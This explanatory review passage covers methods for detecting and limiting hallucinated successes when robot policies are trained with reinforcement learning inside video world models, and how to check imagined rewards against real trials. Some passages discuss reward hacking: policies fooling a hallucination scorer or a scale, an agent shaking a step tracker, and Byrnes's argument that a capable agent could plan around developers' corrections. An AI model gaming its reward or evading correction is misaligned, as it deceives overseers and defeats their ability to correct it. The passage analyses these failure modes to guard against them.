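Chen and colleagues tested the network on 50 video clips from 10 tasks. People had labelled 18 of the clips as hallucinated. The network's AUROC was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.99. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the score the network learns to predict, and leaving it out might improve the network.

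The table shows success in the LIBERO simulator after 200 training steps, with and without the adjustment.

| LIBERO tasks | Without the hallucination score | With it (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

Judging by the rounding, each figure probably comes from 500 attempts. If so, only the gain on Spatial is clearly larger than chance. With α at 1, success on Goal reached 66.2%, but a developer can find the best α only by testing policies outside the world model. Setting α too high wastes rollouts that are still useful despite visual flaws. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for one trained without the hallucination score, a difference that could easily be luck.

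The adjustment is weaker than the formula suggests. At an α of 0.3, even the most suspicious success keeps 70% of its reward. The version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues use also divides the score differences within a group by their spread. If only one of eight attempts earns a reward, this division cancels the reduction, so a reward of 0.7 produces the same update as a reward of 1. If a second attempt earns the full reward, the update still pushes the policy towards the suspicious attempt about 62% as strongly as towards the other. The adjustment therefore has no effect on a group's only success, whether it is a rare true success or a hallucinated one.

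A policy could also learn to fool the hallucination network, as Gumbsch and colleagues' robot learned to fool its scorer. Among passed attempts, training favours those the network rates as reliable, whether or not the rating is right. The 50 test pieces came from recorded trajectories, so they can't show how well the network does on behaviour that has adapted to it. A developer could check this by labelling some video from late in training.

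*Trusting Imagined Futures* removes that pressure by keeping imagined rewards out of the policy update. A second model, the auditor, learns from cases where the reward model gave a high score to actions that went badly in the simulator. A new action sequence replaces an existing training example only if its predicted score is clearly higher and the auditor rates the risk as low. The policy then imitates the recording of the real run. This raised average success to 76.25%, 3.00 percentage points higher than training on the existing examples, and the auditor accounted for 1.47 of those points. The policy can't adapt to the auditor because the candidates are fixed in advance. However, the method needs a real run of every sequence the policy imitates, which gives up much of the benefit of a world model.

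### Starting near the decisive moment

Errors have less time to build up in a shorter rollout. In WoVR, Jiang and colleagues measured a visual error (LPIPS) of 0.047 over 128 generated frames and 0.091 over 512. A robot may spend most of those frames reaching for a mug, and the mug in the video may have drifted by the time the robot closes its gripper.

WoVR therefore starts some of its rollouts just before the task tends to go wrong. The world model receives the first image of a recorded attempt, which fixes the layout of the scene, and four recorded frames from shortly before the likely failure, then generates the video from there. To avoid picking frames by hand for every attempt, the team chose one starting point per task, based on where the original policy usually went wrong. Rollouts that start late tend to need fewer steps, and because the algorithm averages each rollout's update over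 its length, each of their steps has more weight in the update.

On the Spatial and Object tasks in LIBERO, policies averaged a success rate of 82.5% with these late starts and 79.7% without them. The method needs only recordings that the team already had, adds no new score for the policy to exploit, and discards no successes.

Starting late helps only with errors that accumulate before the decisive moment. If the world model turns a missed grasp into a successful one within the first eight frames, starting just before the grasp makes no difference. The fixed starting points may also become less useful as the policy improves and begins to fail elsewhere.

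### Retraining on what the new policy does

As a policy changes, its actions become less like those in the world model's training data, so WoVR retrains the world model partway through. Jiang and colleagues first trained the world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy and improved the policy inside it. They then ran the improved policy in the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for reality, and used 1,000 of the policy's attempts there to update the world model before continuing.

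The gain could have come from more data alone, so the team also trained a world model on 2,500 attempts by the original policy. The table gives average success on the same two sets of tasks, where the original policy succeeded 50.0% of the time.

| Training data for the world model | Success after policy training |
|---|---|
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
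| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added 6.7. The original policy's earlier attempts had apparently covered its behaviour well enough already.

Before the update, the training curves showed that success inside the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, so a developer who watched only the world-model score would have seen steady progress. After the update, the two curves moved closer together. Jiang and colleagues attribute the earlier gap to a growing mismatch between the improved policy and the old world model.

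This remedy can catch plausible-looking errors because it doesn't depend on how the video looks. If the policy has learned a trick that works only in the generated world, the new recordings show the trick failing. They also contain the improved policy's own near misses, which World-VLA-Loop had to collect deliberately for its first world model. Rare true successes stay in the data too. But the policy can find another flaw after the update, and WoVR updates its world model only once.

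Improving the policy and the world model in turns requires real attempts, which are slow to collect. At the 2.4 minutes per real robot rollout that Ma and colleagues cite, 1,000 attempts would take 40 hours. *VLAW*, which also takes this approach, used only 50 real rollouts for each category of tasks. Such attempts seem to be more useful as data for a world model than as direct practice. When Jiang and colleagues used the same 2,500 attempts per set of tasks for GRPO in the simulator itself, average success over four sets rose from 40.5% to 44.6%, compared with 69.5% for WoVR.

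### Collecting data where the model is weak

WoVR's update uses whatever data the improved policy happens to produce. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) instead look for the situations that the world model handles worst. They argue that hallucinations come mainly from gaps in the training data. To test this, they trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks.

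The model failed in three ways. Its image compressor sometimes redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one, before the model had predicted anything. Its predictions sometimes barely depended on the action. In longer rollouts, impossible things happened, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang found three warning signs that require no labels:

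- The predicted code changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again.
- The prediction keeps shifting during the last stages of removing noise.
- Repeated predictions with different noise disagree.

All three signs rise in busy scenes, so Hansen and Wang divide them by how much the scene normally moves. On 9,000 clips the model hadn't trained on, each sign's rank correlation with the rollout's error had a magnitude of about 0.80. However, that error is computed from pixels, and they didn't test whether the signs pick out hallucinated successes.

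The easiest fix was to sample every task equally often in training, because sampling every frame equally often had favoured tasks with long episodes. This made rollouts more accurate without any new data. For tasks the model had never seen, the team used the first warning sign to choose what to record. The world model generated a rollout for each of several action sequences, and in the real simulator the agent carried out the sequence with the strongest warning. MOPO uses the same kind of signal to keep a policy away from unfamiliar situations, whereas the team used it to collect data from them.

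The next table shows how well a planner did on ten new tasks after the world model trained on 50 new recordings per task. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| Source of the new recordings | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with the strongest warning sign | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| People playing | 0.362 |

Targeted collection achieved more than half of the gain from expert data without an expert. Adding recordings of random actions gave worse results than adding no recordings, perhaps because random actions rarely reach the situations that matter for the task. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. A robot that seeks out what the model can't predict could also knock things over, which isn't a problem in a simulator.

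### Correcting predictions without new recordings

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, try to correct a latent world model's predictions without retraining it. They train a small network on real transitions by adding noise to the true next state and having the network learn to remove it. Given a prediction, the network then indicates how each patch of the scene would have to change to become a plausible next state. MEND uses this in three steps:

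1. Detect: if the total change is large, the prediction is suspect.
2. Locate: the patches that need the most change are probably the wrong ones.
3. Correct: move the prediction a little way in the indicated direction.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simple navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. It separated the less accurate half of predictions from the more accurate half with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze. Correction improved nearly every prediction, but only slightly, cutting the average error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. A single correction at the start of a rollout soon lost its effect, so MEND has to repeat it at every step. Each correction can run the small network up to ten times, and each run takes about half as much computation as a prediction by the world model. The team hasn't tested whether the corrections help an agent act better.

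MEND is also poorly suited to hallucinated successes. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could have produced from states that a different action could have produced. If a gripper misses a mug but the mug rises with it anyway, the resulting state is of the second kind, because a better grasp would have led to the same scene. MEND's detector doesn't take the action into account, and a version that did was no more accurate. Correction might even make matters worse if the real transitions come mostly from successful grasps, because the nearest plausible state to a slipping mug could then be one where the gripper holds it firmly.

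RENEW repairs the dynamics with human judgment instead. A person sees two imagined transitions and chooses the more realistic one. With *ℓ* for the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives a transition, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers transition *A* to transition *B* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(A)-\ell(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the world model to match people's choices, which makes realistic transitions more likely only if people are asked which imagined trajectory is more realistic. If they are asked which agent did better, they may well choose one that walks through a wall and reaches its goal in three steps over one that walks around the wall in seven, and so reinforce the error.

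Each such comparison carries little information. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million of them to teach a model from scratch what it could learn from roughly 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing a trained model takes far fewer, especially if they target states where several copies of the model make different predictions. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 targeted comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while 1,600 untargeted ones raised it to 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, untargeted comparisons made the model worse, apparently because training on them overwrote things it had already learned.

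A person would take about four and a half hours to make 1,600 comparisons at ten seconds each. But the answers in these experiments came from a program with access to the true transitions. A person would notice a mug passing through the plate, but might accept a smooth grasp that the program would have marked as wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the repaired models, not the performance of policies trained in them. Their method also requires the probability of each transition, which their small models output directly but diffusion video models don't.

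## Checking generated rewards against real outcomes

A person comparing two imagined grasps can misjudge which one would hold the mug. Trying the grasps on a real robot settles the question, but it takes robot time, and someone has to reset the table afterwards. How much a reward should depend on real results is a question throughout reinforcement learning, and two of the field's pioneers have given a strict answer.

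### Judging the recipe or tasting the cake

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn from grounded rewards, which measure what an action did to the environment. They write that most language models learn instead from "prejudgement", where an expert judges an action without seeing its result. A person can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted rather than rating the recipe by reading it.

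Silver and Sutton object to prejudgement mainly because it limits what an agent can discover. If a strategy is better than it looks to the rater, it gets a low score and the agent drops it. They point to AlphaZero, which learned from self-play and found new strategies in chess and Go, and to AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. In both cases, exact rules determine the result with very little effort, which is rarely possible for kitchen tasks.

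The same limit applies when a model does the judging, but a success detector that scores a finished attempt has an advantage over someone judging only a plan, because it can use the result. If it scores only whether the mug ends up on the plate, the robot can earn the reward with a grasp nobody had thought of. The limit applies again when a rubric also grades the method, as SIMA 2's Gemini scorer does by penalising unnecessary actions.

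Measurements alone don't determine what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide which ones the reward uses. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output the reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of how satisfied they were would then adjust the network. The agent would learn mostly from measurements, with a small amount of human feedback correcting which ones are used. For the mug, the network might start with the weight on the plate and add the force of the landing after the user complains about a chipped rim.

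### Three replies

Many tasks have no ready measurement. For example, most plates don't sit on a scale, and no obvious instrument measures whether a table is tidy. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's argument but objects that they don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. It adds that a single number discards information. A failed software test shows that something is wrong, while the error message may show where. Similarly, a reward of 0 doesn't distinguish a dropped mug from one that never left the table.

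An agent can also game a measurement. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, imagines an agent that is rewarded for the user's step count and attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. The robot could similarly fool a scale under the plate by pressing on the plate with its gripper. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct such faults over time, though they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Byrnes accepts that this works today, when developers can switch an agent off, change the reward and try again, but argues that a sufficiently capable agent would anticipate the correction and plan around it. A policy that only turns camera images into arm movements is unlikely to do that, so correcting the reward between rounds is a reasonable plan for the mug task.

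The third reply is that a judge can be applied to any instruction, while a new measurement may need new equipment. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* relies on this flexibility. It pairs a world model trained on behaviour not tied to any particular task with an off-the-shelf vision-language model as the judge, so a developer can train a policy on a new task without first collecting data to adapt either model.

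But judges seem to do worst where results are hard to verify. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. On one outside benchmark, 88% of the errors were false positives, concentrated in long attempts and in applications where success is hard to verify. Beyond 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots weren't enough to confirm that the agent had finished a long task. A sensible approach is to let a judge score most attempts and to measure the real result on a sample.

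### When a model produces the consequence

Measured and judged rewards differ in how an event is scored. In a generated world, the event itself comes from a model.

| | Score from a measurement | Score from a model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempt | A scale registers the mug's weight | A vision-language model watches the camera video |
| Generated attempt | Code compares the positions of the mug and the plate in the frames | A vision-language model watches the generated video |

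A reward from the bottom row resembles a consequence in that it comes after the action and depends on it. Silver and Sutton might even call the coded check grounded, because they count a material's strength in a simulator as a grounded reward. A materials simulator differs from a video model mostly in how well it can be tested. Engineers can compare the simulator with laboratory samples and learn where its equations hold, whereas a video model may be accurate for one grasp and wrong for a slightly different one.

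Silver and Sutton also describe agents that plan using a world model's predictions, including predicted rewards, and they expect continued experience to correct the model's errors. On that view, a generated reward is a prediction of a grounded one, and it should be trusted to the extent that such predictions have matched real outcomes.

Without those corrections, discovery is again limited, this time by the world model. Suppose the robot tries lifting the mug by hooking a finger through the handle, which no recording shows. The world model may generate a mug that slips off, and the policy would then abandon a technique that would have worked, even if the detector were perfect.

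### Fifty real attempts, five hundred imagined ones

*VLAW* builds the corrections into training. It used a robot arm on five kinds of task: stacking blocks, wiping marks off a whiteboard, opening a book, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. These involve a lot of contact or soft objects, which video models handle badly. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task, and a person labels each one a success or a failure.
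2. The team fine-tunes the world model on these attempts, mixed with the large robot dataset it originally learned from. In the first round, the labels also fine-tune the reward model, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each kind of task, and the reward model picks out the successes.
4. The policy learns to imitate the successes, both real and imagined.

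The imagined attempts start from real images, including images from failed attempts. In one real attempt the robot failed to grasp the scoop, but some of the imagined attempts starting from the same image succeeded, which gave the policy something to imitate. The real failures also improved the world model. When the team replayed recorded actions in it, a version fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations predicted success too often, while the version fine-tuned on the policy's own attempts predicted far fewer false successes.

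The reward model was much less accurate than the final results might suggest. The team checked it on 40 hand-labelled attempts, 22 successes and 18 failures. With plain yes-or-no answers, it passed 15 of the successes and 8 of the failures. With the stricter threshold of 0.8, it passed 10 successes and 2 failures. Accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 65%, but precision rose from 65% to 83%. Neither measure counts hallucinated successes as errors, because the labels describe what happens in the video.

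Precision would be lower on a hard task such as drawing a complete circle, which the starting policy did in 22% of its attempts. If the imagined success rate were also 22% and the reward model's error rates were unchanged, precision would be about 30% with the plain answer and 54% with the threshold. The threshold discards more than half of the true successes, but this matters little when another 500 attempts need only computation. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do, and it recommends a high threshold and a reward that the agent can collect only once.

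The table shows success on the real robot after two rounds, with 50 trials per task. The middle column is for a policy that imitated only its real successes, using the same number of real attempts.

| Task | Starting policy | Real successes only | Real and imagined successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 62% | 88% | 92% |
| Wiping | 46% | 76% | 86% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Scooping | 44% | 74% | 92% |
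| Drawing | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

Of the 40.8-point gain, 29.2 points came without any imagined attempts. The world model added the other 11.6 points, which is unlikely to be luck because it is more than three standard errors over 250 trials per policy. The world model helped most with scooping and drawing. The 4-point differences on stacking and opening a book could easily be chance.

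On the drawing task, the team also tested what each kind of data contributed in the first round. Training on real successes alone gave a 46% success rate, on imagined successes alone 50%, and on both 68%. Using both but with half as many imagined attempts gave 60%. Leaving out the real successes lowered the success rate by 18 points, although there were probably only about 11 of them. With 50 trials per version, that difference is just under two standard errors. The real successes may have helped because they were certain, while many of the imagined ones were probably false. Even the policy that imitated only imagined successes practised in a world model fine-tuned on real attempts, so the test doesn't show how well imagined data would work without any real attempts.

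### Predicting the reward without the rollout

If a generated rollout is only a forecast, an agent could skip the video and forecast the reward directly. Lee and colleagues do this in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, which also provided the earlier error bound for rollouts with a single final score. Their agents write machine-learning programs and must choose which to keep. Running a program can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to reason about how two programs would train and predict which is better. These predictions are right for only about 60% of pairs.

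A World Reward Model takes a task and a set of candidates and outputs the probability that each would perform best if someone ran them all, without describing the run. One such model, the 9-billion-parameter ForeCritic, takes the task description, a report on the data and two complete programs, then scores both in a single pass without generating text. It was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known real test scores.

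The argument for this design starts from the fact that a simulated result contains no new evidence. Let *X* be everything the agent has before running anything, and η*ₖ*(*X*) the probability that candidate *k* would win. A method that picks candidate *k* with probability π*ₖ*(*X*) is right with probability

$$\sum_k \pi_k(X)\,\eta_k(X) \;\le\; \max_k \eta_k(X),$$

however long it spends simulating. If the inputs imply that one program would win 70% of the time, no simulation based on those inputs can choose correctly more than 70% of the time. Only a real run can, even a short one on part of the data.

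Simulating can also make the choice worse, because the score is only a small part of what a world model learns to predict. In an example from Lee and colleagues, two programs succeed 80% and 30% of the time. Each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no log entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse one. A crude model that must use one rate for all 11 entries, including the one for success, estimates (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or 0.16, for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one, so it picks the wrong program every time. The same model fitted only to the success entry picks correctly. Video models have a similar problem, because most of the pixels they learn to predict don't affect the outcome.

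On 12,438 new pairs of programs from 26 tasks, ForeCritic chose the better one 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53% to 62% for general language models. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, and accuracy was 71.5% on pairs where neither program had appeared there. ForeCritic was more accurate when it was confident, choosing correctly 95.2% of the time on the 38% of pairs where it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9.

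The team then put ForeCritic into three existing agents and ran each on ten tasks. ForeCritic replaced real runs during the search in AIDE and ML-Master, and it replaced a language model as the judge in ForeAgent. All three agents still ran the program they submitted.

| Agent | Original score | Score with ForeCritic | Original time | Time with ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 3,164 s | 725 s |
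| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 3,711 s | 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 4,111 s | 884 s |

A fast selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered all three agents' scores, to between 0.472 and 0.499. Each score is an average across tasks, with one run per task, so small differences are unreliable, but the selector saves a lot of time.

Predicting the score directly should work better than using a world model when the whole action is known in advance, the agent only has to choose among candidates, and real outcomes are already known for many similar choices. A finished program can meet these conditions, but a robot policy usually doesn't, because it chooses each movement after seeing the latest image. Training it in a generated world therefore requires the frames as well as the score. A world model is also more suitable for a new task with no labelled outcomes, because it can learn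 from video without scores. The theorem compares the best possible methods, not trained networks, so a video model that has learned how objects move may still choose better than a direct predictor trained on a few hundred examples.

Lee and colleagues leave robotics to future work. The closest robot evidence comes from *Trusting Imagined Futures*, where adding the imagined video barely improved the choice among action sequences. A direct predictor may be enough for such choices, and it could also help decide which imagined attempts are worth running on the real robot.

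### How much 30 real trials can show

A real success rate comes with sampling error. If *p̂* is the share of *n* trials that succeed, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 15 successes in 30 trials, it runs from 33% to 67%. The table gives the interval for other numbers of trials when half succeed, and the robot time at 2.4 minutes per trial.

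| Real trials | 95% interval | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 24 minutes |
| 30 | 33% to 67% | 1.2 hours |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 4 hours |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 16 hours |

Thirty trials are enough to reject a world model's estimate of 85% success for this policy, but not an estimate of 60%. They are even less useful for comparing two policies. When success rates are near 50%, each policy needs about 200 trials for a 10-point difference to equal two standard errors. Thirty trials also have a 40% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 3% of attempts.

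The 100 real attempts per round suggested earlier for the mug task would take four hours each time. A cheaper schedule might be:

- Before training: 100 attempts by the starting policy. They provide data for the replay test, the detector's threshold and the first update of the world model.
- After each round: 30 attempts from randomly chosen start states, labelled by someone who hasn't seen the imagined score.
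- After every third round, and before anyone relies on the policy: 100 attempts.

Over six rounds, this takes 420 attempts and about 17 hours of robot time, compared with 28 hours for 100 attempts per round. Real runs of the highest-scoring imagined rollouts are extra, and they shouldn't count towards the success rate because they aren't a random sample.

A 30-attempt check is too noisy to justify stopping training when the gap grows by 15 points. Growth of that size should trigger a 100-attempt check instead. False alarms are likely over a long run. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have about a 40% chance of at least one.

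### What to repair when the results disagree

Once a larger check confirms a gap, the developer can repeat the replay test on the new real attempts. The fix depends on which results disagree.

| Disagreement | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the same video | Some raters pass a mug that overhangs the rim | Clarify the task definition and relabel |
| The detector disagrees with people, but still scores successes above failures | Good placements score 0.7 and the threshold is 0.9 | Recalibrate the threshold |
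| The detector scores some failures as high as successes | A mug behind the plate scores 0.95 | Add labelled examples and retrain the detector |
| The generated video shows a different outcome from the real attempt | The mug rises with a gripper that missed it | Retrain the world model on the real attempts |

Relabelling comes first, because wrong labels would undermine the other repairs. Recalibration takes the least work, and *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* shows why it can be necessary. For one version of its reward model, the team had only ten successful demonstrations per set of tasks, and used them both to train the classifier and to set its threshold at 0.9. Almost none of the policy's rollouts reached that threshold, so the team lowered it to 0.5. Labelled attempts by the policy itself, including failures, would have been a better basis for choosing the threshold.

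If the replays match reality but the success rates still differ, the problem probably starts when the policy reacts to generated frames. The developer can run the policy from the same starting image in the real and generated worlds and look for where the two videos diverge. Retraining the world model changes the frames the detector receives, so the detector needs another replay test. That test should use real attempts the world model hasn't trained on, so the developer has to set some aside in every round.
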